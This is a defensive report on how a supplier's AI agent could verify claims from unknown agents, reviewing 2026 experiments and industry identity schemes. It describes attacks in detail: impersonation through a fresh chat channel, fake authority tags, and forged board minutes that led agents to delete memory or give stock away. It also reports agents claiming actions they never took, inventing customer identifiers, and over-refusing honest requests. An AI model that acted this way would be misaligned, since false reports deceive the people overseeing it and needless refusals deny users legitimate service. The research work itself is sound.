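The supplier's verifier is itself a language-model agent. A well-designed series of challenges protects the supplier only if that agent asks for proof when it should and acts on the answer, even when a claimant tries to talk it out of doing so.

Developers have written rules for how their models should treat messages from unknown agents. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a model should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should treat instructions from anyone it doesn't work for, including other agents, as information and not as orders. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. A message from an unknown agent would normally reach the supplier's agent in one of those forms, so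 under either document the agent should weigh the message without obeying it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how agents actually behave.

### A false name in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break six agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, the ability to run commands, and access to Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. Each agent had an owner with administrative control.

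One researcher repeatedly asked an agent for private information about other people. The agent refused and referred him to its owner. He then changed his display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. The agent noticed that his permanent Discord user ID didn't match the owner's and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. The agent accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of his identity. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its own name and give him administrative access.

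He had the same account number in the second channel as in the first, where it had exposed him. The agent had no lasting record of its owner's number to compare it with, and Shapira and colleagues suggest adding one to its standing instructions. The supplier's agent needs a similar record of each claimant's key and past failures, available in every conversation, so that a refused claimant can't start afresh by opening a new chat.

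An agent that accepts an impostor can also mislead others. In a later test, a researcher used the same method to pose as the owner and told the agent to warn everyone about a man who had supposedly done something terrible. The agent emailed its whole contact list. Checking the agent's signature would not have helped the recipients, because the false accusation came from the genuine agent.

The agents resisted cruder attempts. One refused more than fourteen requests that used invented administrator tags or fake configuration commands, and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Several researchers also failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded by using a new channel. Failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, particularly when each attacker tries only a few approaches.

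A single system can also lose track of doubts when it summarises a conversation. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that several models approved many more risky actions when a summary left out the note that nobody had verified the claimed permission. The supplier should store each challenge's result in a database field that its agent can't rewrite when summarising.

### A plea that might have been genuine

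In another case, a researcher emailed two agents and claimed to be their owner. He wrote that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts, and that the agents should ignore the impostor until he had recovered the accounts. Both agents immediately called this social engineering (manipulating a target through false identities, borrowed trust or pressure) and refused.

The two agents were right, but their check was poor. They messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and the reply said yes. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer, so the reply was almost no evidence of who controlled it. The agents were also reassured by their agreement with each other, although both relied on that one account.

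The researcher then offered a photograph or answers to personal questions. One agent replied that the researcher was proposing methods he controlled, and that accepting them would let him define what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues find this reasoning sound, but point out that it leaves an owner who really has lost his accounts no way to regain the agents' trust. Neither agent seriously considered that the plea might be genuine.

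Owners and agents can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on a contact route that doesn't depend on the usual accounts. For the supplier, this is the manufacturer's telephone number already on file. The agents in the laboratory had no such route, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used one. Shapira and colleagues describe single cases and give no rates of false acceptance or refusal. The claimants were also people posing as other people, not unknown agents with credentials.

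### Labels and contradicting evidence

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) report rates from a much larger test, although their agents work inside one system. In their benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator divides a task among four subagents. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to decide whose advice to follow and which subagent may act. One subagent has a risky goal, such as carrying out an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, while the other three serve the user.

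The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent that gives, depending on the task, the subagent's model, whether that model is a top or a cheaper one, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Some labels are false. Mao and colleagues wrote 1,890 tasks and tested 16 agent systems built from eight models and three harnesses. A harness is the software through which an orchestrator runs its subagents. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid.

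When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted the risky subagent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. The rates ranged from 48.0% to 100%. They cover only runs with contradicting evidence, which was absent from 73.2% of tasks when orchestrators could choose whom to consult. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, under 3% of all valid runs, so the rates for individual systems may be based on few runs.

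Consulting all four subagents cut the share of tasks in which orchestrators adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. When at least one of the four recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Consulting all four also raised the share of tasks with evidence for the unsafe advice from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with evidence against it from 16.2% to 35.2%.

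The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Orchestrators that correct themselves early may be more careful in other ways, so timing may not explain the whole gap. After a correction from its own model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. These results are reasons for the supplier to finish its checks before the lorry leaves and to get a second opinion from a model from another family.

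Reversing the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to be relatives and vice versa, raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. However, in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the models behind the subagents changed along with the label, so part of the difference may come from the models.

They also compared three defences, with MiniMax-M3 as the only orchestrator. The first hid the labels, the second proved them genuine, and the third forced a check before any subagent changed a file. Each cell below gives a score for missed risks, then a score for harm at the end of the task. Lower scores are better.

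| Defence | OpenCode harness | OpenClaw harness | Pi harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 / 17.6 | 25.7 / 16.7 | 23.1 / 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 16.0 / 18.1 | 19.5 / 14.4 | 14.0 / 22.1 |
| Prove the labels genuine | 20.6 / 24.1 | 26.6 / 16.9 | 15.1 / 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 13.4 / 17.3 | 32.0 / 17.7 | 15.2 / 21.6 |

Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores that Mao and colleagues recorded, more than either alternative did. But final harm fell in only one of the three harnesses and rose slightly in the other two. The forced check worked badly under OpenClaw, which passed a safer response back to the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks and so gave the check little information to use.

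Final harm rose in every harness when the labels were proved genuine, although by only 0.2 under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues argue that this happens because proof makes a label more credible without making the subagent behind it safer. Similarly, the supplier's agent could trust an order too much because a genuine purchasing agent had passed every test of origin, even though it had been hijacked.

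The supplier needs to know the buyer's identity to send an invoice, but it could have ordinary software check the credentials and then give the language model only the terms of the order, without the buyer's famous name. TrustFork did not test this approach. Its subagents were also part of the system and presented no credentials, so the orchestrator never had to challenge an unknown agent or decide whether to deal with one.

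### Stretching a real agreement

A claimant can tell the truth about who it is while exaggerating what the other side has agreed to. Suppose the supplier's agent agreed on Monday to prepare a quotation. On Tuesday the buyer's agent asks for bearings on credit, saying the supplier has already agreed to help with this purchase. The agreement is real, but it doesn't cover credit.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested appeals of this kind over 1,260 episodes. An agent had to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource with help from other agents. Its user had authorised a draft but kept the right to approve publication. A hostile agent then asked the first agent to publish without that approval. The first agent could see the record of what the user had approved. Ordinary software blocked any forbidden publication, so Boots counted what the agent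 requested.

In the main comparison, the agent had earlier agreed to help prepare the brief and to have it reviewed. It requested unauthorised publication in 26 of 60 episodes (43.3%) when the hostile agent closed with a neutral sentence, and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the hostile agent instead invoked the earlier agreement. The increase was 53.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.7 to 65.0). The facts, the proposed action and the user's permissions were the same in both versions. In 32 of the 60 pairs, the agent made the unauthorised request only when the hostile agent invoked the agreement, and no pair showed the reverse.

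The appeal replaced the neutral sentence, which asked the agent to review the proposal "on its merits". Some of the increase may therefore come from removing that request rather than from reminding the agent of a promise. With no earlier agreement, the agent requested unauthorised publication in all 60 episodes. The agreement may have made the agent more careful and the appeal may have cancelled that effect, but the experiment can't settle this because the preceding conversation also differed between these versions.

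In another version, the agent had only acknowledged an earlier message. It made unauthorised requests in just 4 of 60 episodes, but this low count made it look safer than it was, because it wasn't doing its job. It never ordered the research and checking that the task required, and it marked unsupported claims as verified in 38 episodes.

Claims of authority had no measurable effect. For instance, the hostile agent might introduce itself as the verification coordinator and certify a figure for which no record was available. The recipient never marked such a figure as verified, with or without the claimed title. But the recipient asked for unauthorised publication in every episode under both wordings, which shows that a model can be careful about facts while being careless about permission. Because the rate was already 100% without the title, the title couldn't raise it, so this result doesn't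 show that the model resists authority.

Every agent in the experiment had an authenticated identity, so Boots could test only what proof of identity achieves when the sender is genuine but hostile. In a separate set of 80 matched cases, he compared three displays.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorised requests under attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's authenticated identity | 47.5% | 80 of 80 |
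| The same, plus the sources behind each report | 76.25% | 80 of 80 |
| The identity, plus checks of the evidence and the permission | 15.0% | 80 of 80 |

Showing where each report came from made things worse, and Boots doesn't establish why. TrustFork similarly found that proven labels went with more harm, although the two experiments displayed different information. The last row fits the earlier argument for checks outside the model. There, software compared the claims with the available records and gave the agent the results, along with instructions to compare each request with the user's permission. Because the agent got the results and instructions together, the experiment can't show which helped. The combination worked less well for event briefs, 27.5% of which still led to an unauthorised request, compared with 2.5% of resource briefs.

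A remaining failure rate of 15% would be far too high for credit orders if the agent were the only safeguard. In the experiment, the software that held the permissions blocked every unauthorised request. The supplier's order system can do the same, so that an agent deceived by a claimant can only propose a bad order.

Boots also let some hostile agents adapt their argument to the recipient's replies. All 30 recipients of a fixed message committed a violation, as did all 30 that faced an adaptive sender, so adapting could not raise the total. But adaptive senders got recipients to vouch for unsupported claims in six cases, compared with one for fixed messages.

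All these results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two invented tasks, and the hostile agent used the same model. A larger model might compare requests with permissions far more reliably. The recipient also could not challenge the sender. It was given the information about permission at the start, whereas the supplier's agent would first have to ask for a grant and then read it correctly.

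### Agents that seldom check

Much larger models also fail when they have to decide for themselves whether to check. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent manages a user's payments, messages and accounts in simulated applications. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, poses as someone the user might trust and tries to obtain a payment or a password over a long conversation. Specialists in fraud prevention helped design the 320 tasks, half of which are in Chinese and half in English.

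The table gives results for some of the models on the Chinese tasks. "Checks made" is the share of checkable claims that the agent verified with its tools. "Empty claims" counts the times the agent reported an action it hadn't taken, such as a call to the police.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Checks made | Empty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
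| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 195 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 15.3% | 187 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 15.8% | 52 |
| GLM-5 with a safety prompt | 36.9% | 31.8% | 221 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on simulated attacks | 38.8% | 24.7% | 37 |

No model verified even a third of the claims it could have checked. Models that checked more did not tend to resist deception more. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often among the models without extra help, but still gave in on three quarters of the tasks. GPT-6 rarely checked and gave in least often, which He and colleagues attribute to general caution.

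The empty claims are a particular problem for a graduated protocol. If the supplier's agent reports that it has telephoned the manufacturer, the order system may release the bearings even though nobody made the call. A safety prompt made GLM-5 check more claims, but it also increased invented actions from 187 to 221. The order system should therefore look for the telephone record and disregard the agent's report.

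The task design may partly explain why checking is only weakly linked to safety, since a check helps only if the claimant doesn't control the answer. The tasks have four levels. At the first two, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can reach relatives or colleagues who will truthfully deny the story. At the third, the agent can't reach anyone. At the fourth, accomplices have taken over the channels and confirm the attacker's story. Some agents at that level rightly asked for confirmation, then paid with more confidence than before.

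Attack success rose sharply at the third level, and He and colleagues conclude that the availability of a channel is the main defence. But the attacker also knows far more about the user at that level, including past transactions and medical records, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from losing the channel and how much from the attacker's extra knowledge.

Attackers often began with a trivial sum and worked up to thousands, and agents judged each request separately. Deceivers who pay for small orders before cheating on a large one could exploit an escalation rule that also judges each request separately.

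A model's rank also depended on the language of the tasks and the type of attack. The attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 was 18.1% on the Chinese tasks and 43.1% on the English ones, while against Gemini 3.1 it fell from 52.5% in Chinese to 38.8% in English. He and colleagues then had the attacker mix direct commands to the agent into the conversation. On the Chinese tasks, this raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 to 68.8% but lowered it to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, apparently because the commands made that model more cautious. A supplier that chose its verifier by a single score might therefore choose the wrong one for its customers.

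SEA's agents defend a user against people who pretend to be someone else. They don't receive signed credentials or grants, and they verify only when they choose to. A protocol that requires the check would remove that choice, so the low checking rates are stronger evidence for requiring it than for how agents would perform under such a protocol.

### Finding the broken link

To follow the earlier advice to the supplier and choose the challenge that addresses the open doubt, an agent must know what that doubt is. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026, a different group from those behind AgentDID and aCAPTCHA) tests whether a model can do this in conversations about renting a home. The model advises a prospective tenant and sees the conversation in stages. At each stage it chooses to continue, verify, warn or stop, and names the part of the story it suspects.

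Each fraudulent conversation breaks one of four links. The contact may not be who it claims to be, or may be genuine but have no control over the flat. There may be too little independent evidence to tell. Or the contact may direct the payment or documents to an unauthorised place, with everything else in order. This last kind resembles a bearings order that a hijacked purchasing agent redirects to a thief's warehouse. If the supplier's agent asks for a company credential, it will receive a valid one.

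The benchmark's 300 conversations combine 20 situations with the four kinds of fraud and an honest version, each in alarming, neutral and reassuring wording. None of the five models expressly told the tenant to do something unsafe, but the share of fraudulent cases in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Some models intervened but blamed the wrong link, while others named the right link but did not intervene. The strong commercial models had particular trouble with contacts who were genuine but did not control the flat.

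A warning alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood the problem. The wording also affected some models more than others, although the fraud was the same. The five models included two small open ones and two that OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

The conversations were fixed in advance. A model could choose to verify, but the contact's next message didn't depend on that choice, so the contact never answered a challenge. The benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent picks a suitable challenge, but not whether the challenge would have exposed the fraud or how an honest contact would have replied.

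### What checking costs

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how a second check before every action affects ordinary work. A language-model agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and must follow rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In one version, the agent acts directly. In another, the same model also acts as planner and verifier, and the verifier compares each proposed action with the rules and can reject it. Another version uses a verifier that does not have the rules. The study covered 2,970 conversations in all.

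| Model and task | Tasks completed without a verifier | Tasks completed with one | Completed within the rules, without and with | Tokens used with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% and 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% and 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% and 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% and 2.9% | 2.0 times |

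The verifier had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. The largest change, a loss of 3.4 percentage points, is small compared with the variation between runs. The verifier at least doubled the number of tokens used, yet the share of tasks that the agents completed without breaking a rule hardly rose above zero, except for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks.

In the shop, the most common violation was inventing an identifier. One simulated customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent, whose job was to verify the customer, entered a made-up name and postcode. The shop's database accepted them, the agent got into an account, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

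Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's verifier caught 94.1% of forbidden actions in the shop. That is hard to reconcile with their audit, which found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of that model's shop conversations, or with the 0.6% of tasks that it completed within the rules. They propose, but did not test, an ordinary software check that would reject any identifier the agent had not obtained from an earlier lookup. The supplier could build the same rule into its order system, so that a verified customer's name can come only from the program that checked the signature.

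The design also let an agent's last proposal through after three rejections in a row, to keep the conversation moving. This happened in only 28 conversations. The same default would be wrong for a credit order, since a fraudster would only have to keep trying.

When agents were blocked, they failed to find a permitted alternative in nearly 85% of cases and instead repeated themselves or stalled. Telling an honest buyer's agent which proof is missing helps only if the agent can work out where to get it and try again. Both models in the study are small, and their customers were simulated people, not agents with credentials, so a capable purchasing agent might recover much more often.

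In TrustFork, the forced check before any action also raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds under OpenCode and from 132 to 187 seconds under Pi.

An overcautious agent can turn away honest business, which can do far more harm than using extra tokens or time. He and colleagues gave their agents harmless versions of the tasks, in which a real contact made a legitimate request. GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of these requests, and 55.0% with the safety prompt that made it almost immune to the standard attacks. Qwen3-8B, after training on simulated attacks, refused 5.0%. Most of the other models carried out over 86% of the requests, usually without checking them first.

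The cost formula from the start of this report can estimate the losses these rates could cause. Suppose the rates applied to 1,000 orders on credit, ten of them deceptive, and that each fraud cost €40,000 and each refused honest order cost €1,000.

| Agent | Loss from fraud | Loss from refusing honest buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | €72,400 | €445,500 | €517,900 |
| GPT-5.4 with the safety prompt | €2,400 | €544,500 | €546,900 |
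| Qwen3-8B after training | €155,200 | €49,500 | €204,700 |

The agent that let through the most fraud is the cheapest here because honest buyers outnumber deceivers by 99 to one. It left a further 7.5% of honest requests unfinished, which would add about €74,000 to its cost if each were a lost order. On the table's figures, GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper once more than about one claimant in 22 is deceptive. The rates come from simulated household and office tasks, and a supplier's rates could be very different.

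In every harmless task, the verification channels were open and would have confirmed that the request was genuine. GPT-5.4 could have used them before refusing, as could most of the other models before paying.

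## What deployed services and real incidents show

The agents in those experiments often had a way to check a claim and didn't use it, and the same is true of many websites. When ChatGPT opens a web page for a user, its request includes the name "ChatGPT-User". OpenAI publishes the IP addresses these requests come from, so a site can check whether a request with that name really came from OpenAI. For DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, researchers sent false requests under that name to 698,214 websites. Of these sites, 79.7% let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. DataDome doesn't explain the remaining 2.5%.

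An agent gives its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that any program can set to anything. DataDome's test doesn't establish its conclusion that nearly 80% of sites can't tell a genuine agent from an impostor. A shop that shows its catalogue to everyone has no reason to check who is reading it, but it may check carefully before accepting an order. Some of the sites that stopped the request may block every AI agent, including the genuine one. A better test would count the sites that gave the impostor something they refuse to an unnamed visitor. DataDome, which produced the research with Amazon's cloud business and two other companies, sells protection against bots and so gains from an alarming finding.

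DataDome reports that 80% of AI agents offer sites no reliable proof of origin, which it defines as a published list of IP addresses, a lookup of the name registered for an address, or signed requests. Some agents have an ordinary reason for not being on a published list, which is that they run on the user's own computer and use the user's address.

Impostors do exploit copied names. According to a DataDome press release carried by TechIntelPro (2026), AI agents made 7.9 billion requests on DataDome's network in January and February 2026. Some 16.4 million requests falsely used the name of one of Meta's crawlers, and 7.9 million falsely used ChatGPT-User. Together these make up about 0.3% of the total, but that share includes only the impostors DataDome recognised, and it counts requests rather than fraudsters. In one incident, programs copying a shop's catalogue looked like hundreds of thousands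 of visitors from ChatGPT, and one of them opened 109 product pages in five seconds. Somebody trying to get €40,000 of bearings on credit might send only ten requests, so the supplier can't use 0.3% as the share of agents that lie to it about who they are.

DataDome also describes attackers who sent requests through the real services. They used ChatGPT's infrastructure to send a website commands meant for the site's database, and Meta's crawler to look for security holes. Those requests would have passed any test of origin, including a signature check.

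### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its web requests and sites check the signature against a published key, would stop anyone from impersonating an agent just by copying its name. How widely agents and sites use it is less clear. DataDome's count implies that at most a fifth of agents signed their requests, because that fifth includes agents that offered any of three kinds of proof, only one of which was signing.

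Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, keeps a directory of known bots and agents. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, the directory has passed 800 entries and gets about 50 applications a week. Cloudflare prefers that bots identify themselves with Web Bot Auth, a method of signing requests, but the directory includes bots of every kind, so its size doesn't show how many agents sign.

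Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the fraud-prevention company Seon now recognises 17 named agents and verifies the signatures of those that support Web Bot Auth. These signatures identify only an agent's provider, so if the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a large provider, thousands of other customers' requests may carry the same provider's signature.

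Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, compares signed identity to a passport and admits that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Acceptance can also depend on a gatekeeper. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Agent Community objects that an agent must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic to get trusted status, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A minimum volume makes sense for a directory of large crawlers, but the manufacturer's agent, which places a dozen orders a month, might sign every request correctly and never qualify. The supplier can avoid wrongly refusing it by checking the signature against the manufacturer's own domain instead of relying on the directory.

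### What the surveys can support

The supplier needs to know how many honest agents could have passed a challenge in order to interpret a failure. The most often quoted figures come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, and they are hard to establish precisely.

Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that 46% of the more than 1,600 technical leaders Gravitee surveyed authenticate agents with shared API keys. Gravitee (2026) instead gives a sample of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. The method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* adds that the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, at banks and at firms with 250 employees or more. Claw Times, a news site relaying a VentureBeat analysis, gives a sample of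 919 executives and practitioners. The largest figure may combine two surveys, since 750 and 919 add up to 1,669, but none of these sources confirms it.

The meaning of the percentages is also uncertain. Otsuka and colleagues write that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and that the rest use shared keys (45.6%) or credentials borrowed from employees, which would leave 32.5% for borrowed credentials. *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, a blog post by The Nexus Guard that credits the same numbers to another company, lists them as separate findings and says that 45.6% of technical teams use shared keys when one agent authenticates itself to another. If Gravitee asked two questions, one company could belong to both groups, and subtracting the percentages from 100 would not give the share that uses borrowed credentials.

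Another figure seems to have been reversed in one of two sources. According to Gravitee's press release, companies do not monitor or secure 47% of their agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite Gravitee for an average of 47.1% that companies do monitor or secure. The release also includes an estimate that more than 1.5 million of 3 million agents lack protection. That fits Otsuka and colleagues' version better, since 52.9% of 3 million is 1.59 million and 47% is only 1.41 million.

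A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software, found that 44% of respondents use or plan to use static API keys, meaning keys that stay the same for a long time. Gravitee's 45.6% is for shared keys, so the 44% does not confirm it. A static key may belong to a single agent, and several agents can share a key that changes every day. The 44% also includes respondents who only planned to use static keys.

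The surveys make it likely that many honest companies run agents without a key of their own. If the share is near 45%, the supplier's case is close to the earlier example, in which 40% of honest agents couldn't answer a challenge and silence raised the probability of deception only from 10% to 20%. However, all these surveys asked companies about their own agents, and none asked how they treat agents that contact them from outside.

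### When the customer's permission is not enough

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced a ban on AI agents that book flights for its customers without the airline's permission. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that it was the first large American airline to do so. Travellers may still use AI to compare fares and plan trips, but a human must complete the purchase and check-in. The ban also covers browser extensions and agents that book through a travel agency. United changed its contract with passengers so it can cancel such bookings without notice, but it will honour those made before the announcement.

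United doesn't dispute that travellers have authorised their agents. It argues that travellers can't give an agent the right to deal with the airline, even if they give it access to their accounts. Agents can apply for that right, but United had no agreements in place when it announced the ban. The airline is using its power as verifier to refuse agents whose principals really did send them.

Better proof could answer some of United's reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights more fully than others. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline objects to customers sharing their login details, because an agent with a password can also change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. A narrow grant of authority that let the agent buy one ticket up to a stated price, without holding the password, would meet this objection.

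United also points to check-in, when passengers must declare that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items. It says only a human can make this declaration and warns that an agent that makes it could break federal rules. If that is right, no delegation credential can help, because the passenger has no power to delegate the declaration.

The remaining reasons are commercial, and even a perfect challenge protocol would not resolve them. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said that he doesn't want "another middleman", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United surely wants to avoid a surge of them from bots. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, says in Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* that airlines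 worry that AI intermediaries will eventually ask to be paid.

Southwest Airlines, by contrast, made its flights available through ChatGPT. Engadget describes a plugin for booking, while CBS News describes a way to see flights and reach the airline's website. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports a similar split in retail, where Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, and Walmart has a partnership with it. Each of these companies decided about a named provider, which is easier than deciding about an unknown agent because the two companies can settle liability and technical access in a contract before the first request arrives.

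Enforcing a ban also requires detecting the agents. An agent that works in the traveller's own browser, with her password, can look much like the traveller, while one that signs its requests is easy to recognise and refuse. A ban could therefore block mostly the agents that identify themselves. Bryan Becker, a product director at Cloudflare, expects users to switch to agents that ignore the rules if those that follow them can't get in. Otsuka and colleagues predict the same inside companies, where employees whose agents lack official credentials may move them to channels that nobody logs. Neither offers measurements to support the prediction, and Cloudflare sells tools for admitting agents selectively.

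### Forged board papers

A simpler case of false authority occurred in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude run a vending machine in late 2025. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, and a second agent acted as its chief executive.

Joanna Stern described in the newspaper that December how a colleague defeated this arrangement. The colleague gave the vending agent two forged documents, one about the company's legal purpose and the other the minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the board's supposed decisions and accepted them, and the machine gave its stock away.

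A forger can write minutes as easily as a real board can, so the documents were almost no evidence of real authority (a likelihood ratio close to 1), however official they looked. The second agent added almost no protection because it relied on the same papers. The agents should have checked with the people who ran the trial, and a rule that only those people's signed instructions could change prices would have defeated the forgery without relying on the model's judgement. The stakes were small and the journalists were trying to break the machine, so the case can't show how often such a forgery would work in an ordinary business.

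### Four levels of user identity

An airline that deals with a shared agent can't see which customer is behind a request. Becker discusses this problem in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published six days before United's announcement. In his example, as retold by Biometric Update, an assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who authorised it. If one uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three clients lose their access too.

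Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity credential World ID, propose a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. It has four levels of user identification, and a site would choose one based on the risk.

| Level | What the site can recognise | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Judging all the agent's users together |
| Session | Requests from one running copy of the agent | Stopping one session without affecting other users |
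| Account | The same user on a later visit, through an identifier from the operator or a third party | Building up a record for each user |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, through a government identity document or a proof that she is a distinct human | Checking high-risk requests, and recognising someone who returns under a new account |

This is the closest thing to a graduated challenge protocol among the recent industry proposals, but its levels measure only how reliably a site can recognise a user, not what the user approved. At the account level, the shop could identify which of Ezra's clients was behind the disputed purchase, but the client could still deny ordering it. The shop would need a signed grant covering that purchase.

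The levels also depend on whoever supplies the identifiers. A dishonest operator could give one fraudster a new account identifier every day. Giving each person the same identifier on every service prevents this, but it also lets companies combine their records on that person. For the bearings order, proof of a unique human would identify an employee, but the supplier needs to know which company will pay.

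The framework also requires operators to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Suppose an agent serves 1,000 buyers, two of whom are fraudsters. A site that can only block the whole agent turns away 998 honest buyers to stop those two, whereas the operator can remove the two without affecting anyone else. Cloudflare plans to demand evidence of such controls before it gives an operator verified status.

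Both companies have products that would benefit. World ID would satisfy the highest level, and Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says it has more than 40 million users, nearly half of them verified in person. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition behind the framework has not named its members. He adds that Cloudflare expects agents to overtake human visitors soon but gives no figure for their traffic today. Becker has cited a 51% share for bots, but that includes every kind of automated program.

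Some Cloudflare customers can already see whether a personal agent made a login or sign-up request. They can also apply a rule to a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account, to block that account without blocking the agent's other users.

### What companies have released

Other companies have announced products that address parts of the same problem. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is previewing identities that distinguish between agents with the same assigned role. AgentKit lets people lend their World ID to an agent, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. Cloudflare plans to offer wallets that combine identity with spending limits, according to ID Tech Wire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026). Indicio, which issues digital credentials, wants unfamiliar agents to check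 each other's identity and authority.

| Product or proposal | What it is meant to show | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS workload identities | Which running process made a request | Preview |
| Seon's agent checks | Which provider runs an agent, with other signs of risk | Released |
| AgentKit | That a distinct human is behind an agent | Beta version |
| Cloudflare wallets | That a payment fits an allowance, a list of merchants and a maximum sum | Customers could reserve names in August 2026; payments to follow |
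| Indicio's agent credentials | Identity and authority, in both directions | An agent has checked a human's credential; agents checking each other is still a plan |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Which user is behind an agent | Proposal without a timetable |

Of the products a business can buy, Seon's comes closest to an escalation rule. It combines information about the agent, the device, the address and past behaviour, and the business can then approve a low-risk request or ask for more proof of identity. Biometric Update's account gives no false acceptance or false refusal rates, so a supplier couldn't calculate whether the product would save money.

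### Governments and standards bodies

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took public comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026 on its concept paper about identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues find five focus areas in the paper but no guidance that engineers could implement. On 17 February, NIST also launched an initiative on standards for agents. Both are early steps towards a standard, and neither gives the supplier a rule to apply.

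Experts disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or design new ones. Otsuka and colleagues want a new design. They argue that identity systems for people assume a body, a continuous memory and legal standing, none of which agents have. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity want to build on what exists. An IETF draft known as AIMS combines current standards into one architecture, though its security sections are unfinished.

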